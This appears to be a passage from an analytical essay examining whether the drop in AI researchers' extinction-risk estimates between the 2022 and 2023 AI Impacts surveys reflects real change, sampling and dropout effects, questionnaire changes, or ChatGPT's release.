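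It is still possible to work out how unworried the newcomers would have to be. Suppose that opinion at the original venues hadn't changed, so that 48% of their authors still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If s is the 10% share among the newcomers, then

0.58 × 48% + 0.42 × s = 38%

and s is about 24%. Researchers who publish at AAAI or ICLR would have to be half as likely as researchers who publish at NeurIPS to give 10% or more. That would be surprising, given how much these communities have in common. (Among the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 529 had also published at one of the added venues.)

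The same calculation gives an even stranger result for the mean. If the mean at the original venues had stayed at 14%, the newcomers' mean would have to be about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. But if 24% of the newcomers answered 10% or more, their mean can't be lower than 2.4%. Rounding in the published figures could account for that difference, but only if almost all the other newcomers answered 0%. The added venues therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the 2022 respondents also happened to be unusually worried.

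The new venues could explain part of the ten-point drop. If, for example, 33% of the newcomers and 42% of the researchers from the original venues gave an answer of 10% or more in 2023, the overall share would be 38%, and the new venues would account for nearly four of the ten points. Grace and colleagues could settle this by publishing the 2023 answers from NeurIPS and ICML researchers separately.

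### People who quit partway

In 2022, 179 of the 738 respondents didn't answer the long-run impact question, compared with 74 of 2,778 in 2023. All 179 could be people who quit the 2022 survey early, since 202 didn't finish it. In 2023 the question was on the third page, and respondents apparently couldn't continue without answering it.

If the people who quit in 2022 were less worried than those who stayed, the 48% was too high. About 268 of the 559 people who answered gave 10% or more. The share among all 738 respondents would have been 36% if the 179 who quit had all answered below 10%, and 61% if they had all answered 10% or more. The range for 2023 is only 37% to 40%, because few answers are missing.

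The two ranges overlap, so dropout alone could just about explain the fall in the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more. The 2022 share would have been 38% if the 179 people who quit had also answered and only about 12 of them had put the risk that high. That is 7% of those who quit, compared with 48% of those who stayed. A few researchers may have quit because a survey about AI catastrophe irritated them, but many others must have been bored, busy or interrupted, and it is hard to see why those people would be so unworried.

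Dropout can explain at most about three and a half points of the five-point fall in the mean, and probably much less. Even if all of the 179 had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still higher than the 9% of 2023.

The 95% completion rate in 2023 also leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing. Including them, 81% of those who opened it finished. It isn't clear how many people opened the 2022 survey and answered nothing, but at most 27 of its 738 respondents could have done so, because at least 711 gave a forecast for one of the milestones.

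Together, dropout and the new venues could account for most of the ten-point fall, though neither could alone. Suppose that 30% of the people who quit in 2022 would have given 10% or more, and that the 2023 share at the original venues was 42%, as in the example above. The 2022 share would then have been 44% instead of 48%, and the fall would shrink to two points, which chance could easily produce. Nothing shows that these numbers are right, but they aren't far-fetched, and they make the ten-point fall look much less secure than a significance test suggests.

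### People who never answered

Nonresponse bias is potentially a bigger problem, because many more people are missing. In the comments under Grace's March 2023 post, one reader asked whether researchers who worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, were more likely to complete a survey that only 17% answered. Another objected to the logos on the questionnaire, which included those of AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for warning about extinction from AI. This reader thought the respondents were probably people who already knew these groups from LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic.

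A larger sample reduces random sampling error, but not the error that comes from who chooses to answer. Someone made the common mistake of overlooking this when they replied that bias was likely to be "small/inconsequential, given the sample size".

Suppose that 30% of all researchers would give at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that 20% of these worried researchers answer the survey, compared with 15% of everyone else. If AI Impacts invites 4,000 people, 240 worried researchers and 420 others will respond, so worried researchers will make up 36% of respondents. If it invites 18,000 people, 1,080 worried researchers and 1,890 others will respond, which is again 36%. The larger survey's confidence interval will be about half as wide, but it will still be centered on 36% instead of 30%.

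The response rate alone isn't enough to tell how large the bias is. Of all the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022, the share who would have given 10% or more could be anywhere from 6%, if none of those who didn't answer would have, to 93%, if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires information about the people who didn't answer.

AI Impacts argues that worried researchers probably didn't inflate the results much. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have based their decision to take part on their views about extinction. Recipients could follow links to earlier surveys or look up the senders, but Grace doubts many did. She also points out that hardly anyone quit the 2023 survey on reaching the questions about extinction. If the subject put many people off, more should have quit at that point.

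That last argument works much better for 2023 than for 2022, when 27% of respondents didn't finish. Grace's defence is mostly about the 2023 survey. She says the others were very similar, but they differed in this respect.

AI Impacts also compared 369 people who responded in 2023 with 589 who didn't, using public information about their careers. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Grace and colleagues conclude that none of these differences would affect the results much. Women expected less extreme outcomes, for example, but they were only about a tenth of each group.

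The comparison is useful, but it can't detect bias that is unrelated to demographics. Two male academics of the same age from the same country can have different views about extinction, and the one who worries about it may be more likely to fill in the survey.

A more direct check is to compare respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer for people with a particular interest in the subject. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as the whole sample. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about AI, so the overall median doesn't depend on people with a particular interest in the subject.

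This is a good answer to the claim that worried researchers caused the 5% median. It is less useful for the mean, which depends heavily on the people who give very high probabilities. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and that some bias must remain. She has suggested measuring it by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ.

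There is also some evidence that people declined the survey because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 did, and two mentioned consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands can't show how common such motives are.

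### Bias in the level and bias in the change

Most of this debate is about whether researchers are as worried as the surveys suggest, not whether they became less worried. If worried researchers were equally overrepresented in both years, both results would be too high, but the difference between them would be roughly right.

If worried researchers, meaning those who gave 10% or more, were r times as likely to respond as everyone else, the odds of a respondent being worried would be r times the odds in the whole population. If they were twice as likely to respond in both years, the observed shares of 48% and 38% would correspond to true shares of 31.6% and 23.5%. Both surveys would have greatly overstated how common the worry was, but the true share would still have fallen by eight points.

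Response bias could explain the whole fall only if it changed between the surveys. The odds of a respondent being worried were 48 to 52 in 2022 and 38 to 62 in 2023, so the response rate of worried researchers, relative to that of the others, would have to have been about one and a half times as high in 2022 as in 2023. For example, the true share of worried researchers could have been 38% in both years if 17% of them and 11% of the others answered the question in 2022, and 15% of both groups answered it in 2023.

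Response rates do differ that much between some groups. Women and highly cited researchers responded at roughly two thirds of the usual rate. But here the difference would have to exist in one survey and be gone fifteen months later, even though the invitations were similar and the payment was the same for most people.

The mix of people who answered may have changed because the invitations were different. MIRI's logo was on some of the 2022 invitations, whereas the 2023 emails named the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts. Grace tried several combinations of logos and affiliations in 2022, including none, and found no systematic effect on response rates, which were 8–9% for each combination before reminders. She says that this wasn't a careful experiment. The mix of people could also differ even when response rates are equal, because a logo could attract some worried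 researchers and put off the same number of sceptics.

The survey was also much better known by 2023, because newspapers had quoted it for months. This could have encouraged worried researchers to take part, in which case the true fall was larger than the observed one. It could equally have encouraged researchers who were annoyed by the coverage and wanted to correct it. It's hard to say which effect was stronger, because AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents only for 2023.

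The direct extinction questions provide a partial test of whether a less worried set of people answered in 2023. If worried researchers had been one and a half times as overrepresented in 2022 as in 2023, they should have pushed up the 2022 answers to those questions too. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the general extinction question. If real opinion had not changed, the share in 2022 should have been about 57%, but it was at most 50%. The 2022 figure is based on only 149 people, so chance could explain the gap. Still, the gap counts against a less worried set of respondents in 2023, whether the cause was the venues, the dropouts or the people who never replied.

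### Differences between groups of respondents

When a group's share of respondents changes, the overall mean shifts by the change in share multiplied by the difference between the group's mean and everyone else's. Both have to be large to produce a five-point fall. For example, if a group's share grew by 20 percentage points and its mean was five points lower than everyone else's, the overall mean would fall by only one point.

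A change in respondents' regions might affect the two kinds of question differently. On the long-run impact question in 2023, people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia were more optimistic than people who had done theirs in North America. Their median for "extremely good" was 15%, compared with 10%, and their median for "on balance bad" was 10%, compared with 15%. Yet on the direct extinction questions, the median for the Asian group was 10%, compared with 5% for people from North America and Europe.

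If the added venues brought in more researchers educated in Asia, that could have made answers to the long-run impact question more optimistic without lowering answers to the other questions, which is roughly what happened. However, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region, so there is no sign of a large effect on that outcome. Grace and colleagues don't report how the regional mix changed between the two years.

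Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noticed that respondents gave more moderate answers throughout the survey in 2023. In *AI Impacts Survey*, he suggests this might be because new people were entering the field as it became more mainstream. They can't have entered because of ChatGPT, since everyone in the 2023 sample had published in 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year.

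The figures on experience don't support the idea either. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 51% of those who had been in their current field for at least ten years and 48% of those with at least twenty. If newer researchers are more worried, an influx of them should have raised the estimates.

How much people had thought about the subject may matter less than Grace and colleagues suggest. They report that 71% of those who had thought about it a lot gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, which conflicts with their other results. The January 2024 preprint has the same number, so the journal didn't introduce the error. A likely explanation is that two figures in one column are the wrong way round:

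| Share giving more than 10% to each outcome | Had thought little | Had thought a lot, as published | Had thought a lot, with the figures swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 68% | 41% | 71% |
| Extremely bad | 34% | 71% | 41% |

Swapping them removes the conflict, provided that "more than 10%" means "10% or more". About 37% of the remaining respondents, who had thought about the subject a moderate amount, must have given 10% or more for the overall share to be 38%. The shares for the three groups then form a sensible sequence of 34%, 37% and 41%. The swap also fits the medians, because the people who had thought a lot had a median of 15% for "extremely good", which would be impossible if only 41% of them gave more than 10%. Anyone with the public data could check this.

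If the swapped figures are right, having thought about the subject made only a small difference to the answers. Even if everyone in the 2023 sample had thought about it a lot, 41% would have put the risk at 10% or more, well below the 48% in 2022. Losing some keen respondents between the surveys could then explain only a small part of the fall.

### Asking the same people twice

The best way to remove these problems is to compare the same researchers' answers in both years. AI Impacts hasn't published such a comparison for 2022 and 2023, although it must have invited many people twice, since researchers often publish at these conferences year after year. The public data are anonymized, so outsiders can't match each person's answers across the two surveys.

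The 2022 survey included what AI Impacts called a "matched panel" of people who had taken part in the 2016 survey or in the 2019 survey run by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. The panel therefore allows comparisons only between 2022 and those earlier years.

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues recontacted people from the 2016 survey and matched the answers of 49 of them across three years. They believed no one had done this before for forecasts of AI progress. A sample of 49 is too small to detect a modest change in average risk estimates, and people who agree to answer twice may be unusual.

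A panel wouldn't have to be enormous, though, because each person's answer would be compared with their own earlier answer. If answers to the general extinction question had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points in both years, and the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.6, the standard error of the average change among 100 people would be 22 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6) / 100), or about 2 points. That is almost as precise as the comparison between 149 people in 2022 and 1,321 different people in 2023, and a change in the venues used for recruitment couldn't affect the panel's result.

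## How wording and question order affect the comparison

AI Impacts worded all three repeated questions the same way in 2022 and 2023, so a misleading phrase would have distorted both years' answers. But it changed some questions earlier in the survey. In 2023, about half of respondents first rated a list of possible harms from AI, and a much smaller share than in 2022 answered questions about whether AI would make technology advance explosively fast. Either change could have lowered the answers to the long-run impact question even if opinion had stayed the same, though the effects would have to be surprisingly large to explain the whole fall.

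### What stayed the same

The long-run impact question is worded the same in AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire as in the 2023 version that Grace and colleagues print, including the five outcomes, the examples in brackets and the instruction to make the probabilities add up to 100%. The two direct extinction questions also have identical wording in both surveys.

The questions appeared in roughly the same places in both surveys. The long-run impact question was on a page headed "3 of 7" in 2022 and on the third page in 2023, and the direct extinction questions came near the end both times. Judging by the number of usable answers, about 70% of respondents in each year started with questions about when HLMI will arrive, and the rest started with questions about the automation of jobs.

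The 2022 questionnaire has two pages on AI safety shortly before the direct extinction questions. One is about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. The other has an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals could do great harm. Someone who had just read this argument might well give a higher probability of losing control of AI. In 2023 about half of the respondents got each page. The split in 2022 is less clear because AI Impacts exported the questionnaire without the routes people took through it.

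AI Impacts lists "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" among the differences between the surveys, along with the 100-year question and several new topics. Two of these changes matter most for the long-run impact question:

| Questions on other topics | Share of respondents in 2022 | Share of respondents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven scenarios of possible harm | None | 48% |
| Intelligence explosion | At least 52% | At most 32% |

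### The eleven scenarios

In 2023, half of the respondents (1,345 people) rated how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, from "no concern" to "extreme concern". AI Impacts says that this group considered "everyday risks", such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up.

The eleven also included less ordinary risks, such as dangerous groups using AI to make engineered viruses, a powerful AI with badly set goals "causing a catastrophe", and AI systems with the wrong goals reducing humans' role in decisions. The last two are close to the subject of the loss-of-control question.

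The list could have raised or lowered later answers. After reading about several ways AI could go wrong, a respondent may find disaster easier to imagine and give it a higher probability. Or they may start to see misinformation and inequality as the typical harms of AI, and move some probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad". Only the second effect could help explain the fall.

That effect would have to be very large to explain the whole drop. If the people who didn't rate the scenarios answered as respondents had in 2022, 48% of them would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. For the overall share to be 38%, the share among people who did rate the scenarios would have to be about 28%. The mean would have to be 14% in the half who didn't rate them and about 4% in the half who did. It seems very unlikely that a page of questions about deepfakes and hiring bias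 could lower the answers that much.

A smaller effect is quite possible, and the public data allow a simple test for one. AI Impacts randomly assigned half the respondents to rate the scenarios and gave the other half different questions at that stage. If the two groups' answers to the long-run impact question differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier questions caused the difference.

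With about 1,350 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference in the 10% share would be about 3.7 percentage points. Since only half of the respondents rated the scenarios, a difference that large would move the overall share by less than two points. The test could therefore detect any effect large enough to explain much of the ten-point fall. The same comparison would work for the direct extinction questions, but with half as many people or fewer.

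An even simpler approach is to leave out everyone who rated the scenarios and compare the rest with the 2022 respondents. This would raise the standard error of the change in the 10% share only from 2.3 to 2.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller 2022 sample.

Grace and colleagues don't report either comparison, and nobody else seems to have published one. They did test a similar but much smaller change. In the question about prioritizing AI safety research, half of the respondents in 2023 saw an extra example of such research, on finding and reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were almost the same as the other half's (p = 0.56). This is only mildly reassuring, because adding one example to a question about research priorities is very different from putting eleven scenarios before a question about catastrophe.

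### The intelligence explosion questions

In 2023, AI Impacts added the scenarios but cut back on a set of questions about an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems could take over research and development, improve themselves and so make technology advance much faster. The set's three parts cover whether an argument for such an explosion is broadly correct, how likely technological progress is to speed up dramatically after HLMI arrives, and how soon machines would then become "vastly better than humans at all professions".

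In 2022 these questions were on page 2, immediately before the long-run impact question. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, one part had 386 answers, so at least 52% of the 738 respondents saw some of these questions. Probably almost everyone who got that far did, since the three parts had 1,096 answers in total, almost two for each of the 559 people who answered the long-run impact question. In 2023 the three parts had only 879 answers in total, and the survey had 2,778 respondents, so at most 32% saw any of them.

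This could matter because the questions encourage people to imagine a dramatic future. Someone who has just estimated the chance that machines will far surpass humans at everything may find a "more or less neutral" overall effect harder to believe, and may put more probability on both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". If fewer people had such thoughts in mind in 2023, probability should have moved from both extremes to the moderate outcomes, and it did. The direct extinction questions came several pages later, when the effect may have worn off.

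The explanation fits the pattern better than the scenarios do, but the effect would still have to be large. Even if everyone saw the questions first in 2022 and nobody did in 2023, seeing them first would have to raise the mean for "extremely bad" from 9% to 14%. It would also have to raise "extremely bad" much more than "extremely good", whose mean fell by only a point between the surveys.

The 2016 survey gives another reason for doubt. It included the same set of questions, which at least 232 people answered, yet AI Impacts reports a mean of 9% for "extremely bad" that year. If the questions came in the same order, thinking about an intelligence explosion wasn't enough to produce an answer like the one in 2022.

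If the 2023 survey asked these questions before the long-run impact question, anyone could use the public data to check whether they affected the answers, by comparing the third of respondents who answered them with everyone else. If it asked them afterward, only a new experiment would show whether they have an effect.

### Five outcomes or a single number

The long-run impact question differs from the direct extinction questions in format as well as wording. In the 2022 form, each of the five outcomes had a box that started at 0%, with a running total underneath. A respondent could reach 100% using the first four boxes and leave "extremely bad" at 0% without deciding that it was impossible. Each direct question had a single blank box.

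People who have no idea may also answer the two formats differently. Some will write 50% in a single box to mean that they don't know, but might put 20% in each box when there are five. This would make the highest answers to the direct questions higher than those to the long-run impact question, which would raise the mean for the direct questions but hardly affect the median. It may partly explain why general extinction had a much higher mean than "extremely bad" in 2023 but the same median. It can't be the whole reason, because the formats were apparently the same in 2022 and the means were much closer then.

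Because the probabilities for the five outcomes must add up to 100%, the mean for "extremely bad" can also fall when researchers change their minds about ordinary outcomes without reconsidering the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a researcher in 2022 gave 25% to "on balance good" and 15% to "extremely bad", and a year of using helpful AI tools then convinced them to raise "on balance good" to 35%. They would have to take ten percentage points from the other four outcomes, and might take three of them from "extremely bad" just to keep the total at 100%. Their answer to a direct extinction question could stay the same.

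The long-run impact question also assumes that HLMI will exist, which the direct questions do not. The link between the two is

P(extinction) = h × a + (1 − h) × b

where h is the probability that HLMI ever exists, a is the probability of extinction from AI if it does, and b is the probability of extinction from AI if it doesn't. (For simplicity, "extinction" here includes disempowerment.) In principle, a could fall while the total stays the same, as long as h rises. If b is zero, for instance, a fall in a from 14% to 9% would leave the total at about 8.4% if h rose from 60% to 93%.

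A stronger expectation that HLMI would arrive can't explain the actual figures, although respondents in 2023 did expect it sooner and so may also have thought it more likely to arrive at all. A researcher whose answers matched the 2023 means would have a value of at most 9% for a and a total of 16.2%. For these to be consistent, b would have to be at least 16.2%, or at least 23.4% if h were 50%. This would mean that AI that never matched human workers was much more dangerous than AI that did.

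A few people may believe something like that. One reader of AI Impacts' announcement on LessWrong commented that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed HLMI. A respondent who shared this view could reasonably include such a disaster in their answers to the direct questions but not to the long-run impact question, which is about the effects of HLMI. But probably too few researchers reasoned this way to explain a seven-point gap.

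### Why the narrower question drew higher answers

The loss-of-control question drew higher answers than the general extinction question in both years, even though it is narrower. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that noise or the representativeness heuristic might explain the gap. Noise is now an unlikely explanation because the gap appeared again in the much larger 2023 survey.

The representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a familiar picture. It can make a detailed story seem more likely than a vague one, even though adding details cannot make a story more likely. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" includes a cause that respondents know from films and from the debate about AI safety. With "future AI advances", they have to think of a cause themselves, and some may not think of a convincing one.

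Some respondents may also have misread the question, which is about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction". A hurried reader could assume that humans will be unable to control these systems and estimate only how likely that would be to cause extinction. That probability could be much higher than the one AI Impacts wanted, so the misreading could raise answers even without any bias in judging probabilities.

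The 100-year question also narrows the general question, but with a time limit instead of a named cause, and its answers were lower, as logic requires. In 2023 the 10% share was six points lower with the time limit than without it, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Researchers therefore do respond to the exact wording, though naming a cause seems to raise their answers.

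These comparisons also give a sense of how much a few words can affect answers. The deadline's effect was more than half as large as the fall on the long-run impact question, so even a small edit to that question between the surveys would have made the comparison almost worthless.

The loss-of-control anomaly has little bearing on whether opinion changed. The gap between the two questions' mean answers changed by much less than the margin of error, so whatever raised the answers to the narrower question seems to have done so in both years.

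### What respondents counted as extinction

Every question covers other outcomes as well as extinction. AI Impacts says it added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to the direct questions because it was interested in any future that would effectively be the end of humanity, even if some people were still alive. A future in which most people lose their jobs but can still vote out their governments presumably wouldn't count.

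It is unclear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. Grace lists this among the survey's most serious limitations and thinks the share may be low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often say other things worry them more than extinction. She accepts that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can be misleading, especially if that phrase brings to mind different causes than "disempowerment" does.

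This uncertainty is greater for the question about long-run impact, which mentions extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. One respondent may reserve that label for human extinction, while another may include mass unemployment or widespread surveillance. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people explain aloud what they thought each one meant as they took the survey. This should have revealed gross misunderstandings, but it couldn't ensure that thousands of respondents agreed on which outcomes count as extremely bad.

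The ambiguity makes the answers hard to interpret, but it could have lowered the mean only if researchers changed which outcomes they counted as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". By October 2023, people had been arguing in public for months about whether AI could literally kill everyone. Respondents may therefore have taken the example of extinction more seriously than those in 2022 and stopped counting lesser disasters. The mean would then have fallen even if they thought each particular disaster was as likely as before.

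The wording of the direct questions leaves less room for such a shift, which could explain why their means didn't also fall. But this is only a guess that fits a few averages.

AI Impacts may have some direct evidence of whether respondents interpreted the questions differently in the two years. The 2022 questionnaire has an optional box after the long-run impact question for "comments on your interpretation of this question", and a random subset of respondents in 2023 also got open questions. An easy way to look for a change would be to read both sets of comments without knowing which year each came from, and count how often people mention harms short of extinction.

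### Examples of rare events

A more radical objection is that people's answers to questions like these hardly mean anything. Karger and colleagues found evidence for this in a 2023 study of existential risk forecasts, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They asked college graduates in two different ways how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million.

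The people who gave the lower estimates had first seen the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X" rather than as a percentage. The experiment as described therefore changed two things at once, and either could have had a large effect. A percentage box encourages whole numbers between 0 and 100, and entering a number as small as 0.000005 takes more effort.

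In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several reasons for thinking this isn't a big problem for the survey. A respondent who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many also answered 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if all of these were confused attempts to express tiny numbers. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and even if it is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable.

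These are good arguments against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and failed to write it down, but they are less effective against the idea that respondents had no definite number in mind. Someone with only a vague sense that the risk is "small but not negligible" might sincerely write 5% in a box for percentages and 1 in 10 million after reading about lightning.

Grace also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought a lot about AI risk should give lower numbers, because they would have come across such examples by now. They give higher ones. On the direct extinction questions in 2023, their median was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it only a little. However, worried people are more likely to think about the subject, which could hide any lowering effect of the examples.

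Machine learning researchers may also be harder to sway than college graduates in general, since they work with probabilities. Nobody seems to have tried the experiment on them. In its next survey, AI Impacts could easily do so by showing a random tenth of respondents the lightning example and asking them for odds.

The experiment is less of a problem for the comparison between 2022 and 2023 than it appears, because both surveys asked for percentages and neither gave examples of rare events. If the format inflated the answers, it did so in both years. But the experiment shows that a survey can change people's answers enormously without changing their opinions, so the less obvious effects of earlier questions are worth testing properly.

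### When the same wording can still mislead

A flaw in a question can distort the comparison even if the wording is identical in both years. The flaw cancels out only if it adds the same number of percentage points to the answers each year. If it doubled everyone's answers, it would also double any change.

The surveys' forecasts of when AI will match humans show how much wording can matter. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task and others when they will be able to do every job, which should be nearly the same thing. It defined both the same way in each survey. Yet Grace and colleagues report that the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the one for jobs moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Both results suggest that researchers came to expect such AI sooner, but they differ widely on how much sooner.

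Critics of the survey have mostly asked whether its wording exaggerates the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected AI Impacts had framed its questions under the influence of its funders, several of whom had supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Even if the critics are right, wording that exaggerates the danger in both years can't by itself make the answers fall.

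The format of the boxes, the named cause in the loss-of-control question and the lack of examples of rare events are flaws present in both surveys. They make 5% or 16% unreliable as a precise measure of what researchers believe, and they may have exaggerated or understated a real change, but they are unlikely to have created a false one. A false change is more likely to come from AI Impacts adding or cutting questions earlier in the survey, or from a shift in what people understood by "extremely bad". The long-run impact question is more likely to be affected by both than the direct extinction questions are, because it came soon after the altered pages and its worst outcome is more loosely defined.

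## Whether the change can be put down to ChatGPT

The two surveys can't show whether ChatGPT changed researchers' answers about extinction, because many other things happened between them and there was no comparison group of researchers who missed the chatbot's release. Answers to other questions can still make some explanations more likely than others. Researchers in 2023 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner than those in 2022 had, but their views on AI safety were almost the same. So it is unlikely that many had decided that AI was easy to control or that fears of extinction were hype.

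### What else changed

| Question | Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | Year | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | Year | 2164 | 2116 |
| Priority for AI safety research | "More" or "much more" | 68% or 69% | 70% |
| Importance of Russell's problem | "Very important" or "among the most important" | 58% | 54% |
| Value of working on Russell's problem today | Less or much less than other problems | 40% | 30% |
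| Difficulty of Russell's problem | Harder or much harder than other problems | 57% | 57% |
| Concern about AI comes from misunderstanding | "To a large extent" or "almost entirely" | 59% | 55% |

The forecasts changed most. The date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then by thirteen years in about fifteen months. The date for full automation of labour moved more than 25 years later between 2016 and 2022, so over half of the 48-year drop that followed only reversed that rise. The exact dates also depend on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves, as Tom Adamczewski explains in his analysis for AI Impacts.

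Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues report that forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year.

Support for AI safety research hardly changed. AI Impacts gives 69% for 2022 and Grace and colleagues give 68%, the sum of the rounded shares for "more" (35%) and "much more" (33%). Only 263 people answered in 2022, so the margin of error on the change is about six points. The question also asks how much society should prioritize the research compared with how much it does now. If respondents thought society was already doing more by 2023, an unchanged answer means they wanted a higher level than before.

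The share of researchers who called Stuart Russell's problem of AI with slightly wrong goals very important or among the most important fell by four points. Chance could easily explain that if about as many people answered this question in 2022 as answered the one on safety research. The share who thought the problem less valuable to work on than other problems fell by ten points. A drop that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and it suggests that researchers were more concerned in 2023.

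The last question in the table was about how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstanding AI research. Grace and colleagues think the answers may reflect a view that the general public misunderstands AI, so a respondent could attribute most public fears to misunderstanding and still be worried. The four-point fall is within the margin of error even if everyone who reached that part of the 2022 survey answered the question.

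### Events between the surveys

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much more capable model |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
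| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position on the EU's AI Act |
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| 6 September 2023 | California's governor signs an executive order on AI |

Some events that writers associate with the 2023 survey came too late to affect it. Grace and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI in describing the eventful year before the survey, but he signed it on 30 October, six days after the survey closed. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists Google's Gemini among that year's launches, but Google didn't release it until December.

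### Why a before-and-after comparison can't isolate ChatGPT

The difference between the two surveys is the sum of several things:

observed change = effect of ChatGPT + effects of other events + existing trend + changes in the sample and questionnaire + chance

Comparing the surveys can't show whether ChatGPT raised or lowered researchers' answers, because it gives only the total change from all causes. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell by five percentage points. It would also have fallen by five if ChatGPT had raised it by four, by making powerful AI seem close, and everything else had lowered it by nine.

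The existing trend is also uncertain. The mean was 9% in 2016 as well, so 2022 may have been the unusual year, and the answers might have fallen back even without ChatGPT.

All the researchers had heard of ChatGPT by the 2023 survey, but its effect might be roughly estimated by comparing those who had more to do with language models with those who had less. In both years, AI Impacts asked a random subset of respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. If the mean had fallen by, say, eight points among language researchers and three among roboticists, the extra five points might be due to language models. The 2022 groups would be tiny, though, and ChatGPT may have changed roboticists' answers too.

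For the timelines, comparing tasks gives a rough check. If language models caused the shift, forecasts for writing and answering questions should have moved more than forecasts for physical tasks and games. Grace and colleagues' test results partly fit this. The time until AI could write a bestselling novel or story fell by six years, and the time until it could give good answers to questions with no definite answer fell by five. About fifteen months of each drop is just the time between the surveys, because the test compares how many years away people put each task. The times for folding laundry, assembling Lego and playing StarCraft hardly fell. But the time until a robot could win a five-kilometre street race fell by three and a half years, while the time until AI could write a good school essay fell by only about fifteen months.

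Language models therefore probably helped bring the timelines forward. But researchers can expect AI sooner without changing their view of how dangerous it is, and the questions about catastrophe have no equivalent of the laundry task.

### Language models seemed easier to steer

Chatbots take instructions in ordinary language and usually interpret them as the user intended. Russell compares the danger of advanced AI to the stories of the genie and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A researcher who had expected AI to follow instructions that literally might have found ChatGPT reassuring.

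If this had happened widely, respondents in 2023 should have rated Russell's problem as easier, less important and less valuable to work on. But the same share in both years thought it was harder than other problems, and respondents in 2023 rated work on it as more valuable than those in 2022 had. Answers to the loss-of-control question should also have fallen clearly, but they barely changed.

Some of the answers do fit the explanation. The share who called the problem "among the most important problems in the field" fell from 21% to 13%, and the share who thought it "much harder" than others fell from 26% to 21%. Mowshowitz was puzzled by the first drop and wondered whether it was noise. But the share who thought the problem unimportant or not real also fell, from 18% to 14%, so respondents seem to have moved towards the middle instead of dismissing the problem. Mowshowitz also wrote that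 estimates of the problem's difficulty rose modestly, which the published figures don't support.

The 2023 survey had better questions for testing this explanation, but AI Impacts didn't ask them in 2022, so nobody knows whether respondents would have answered differently before ChatGPT. Respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, several of them related to trustworthiness and control. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. On a separate question, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

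### Researchers reacted against publicity about extinction

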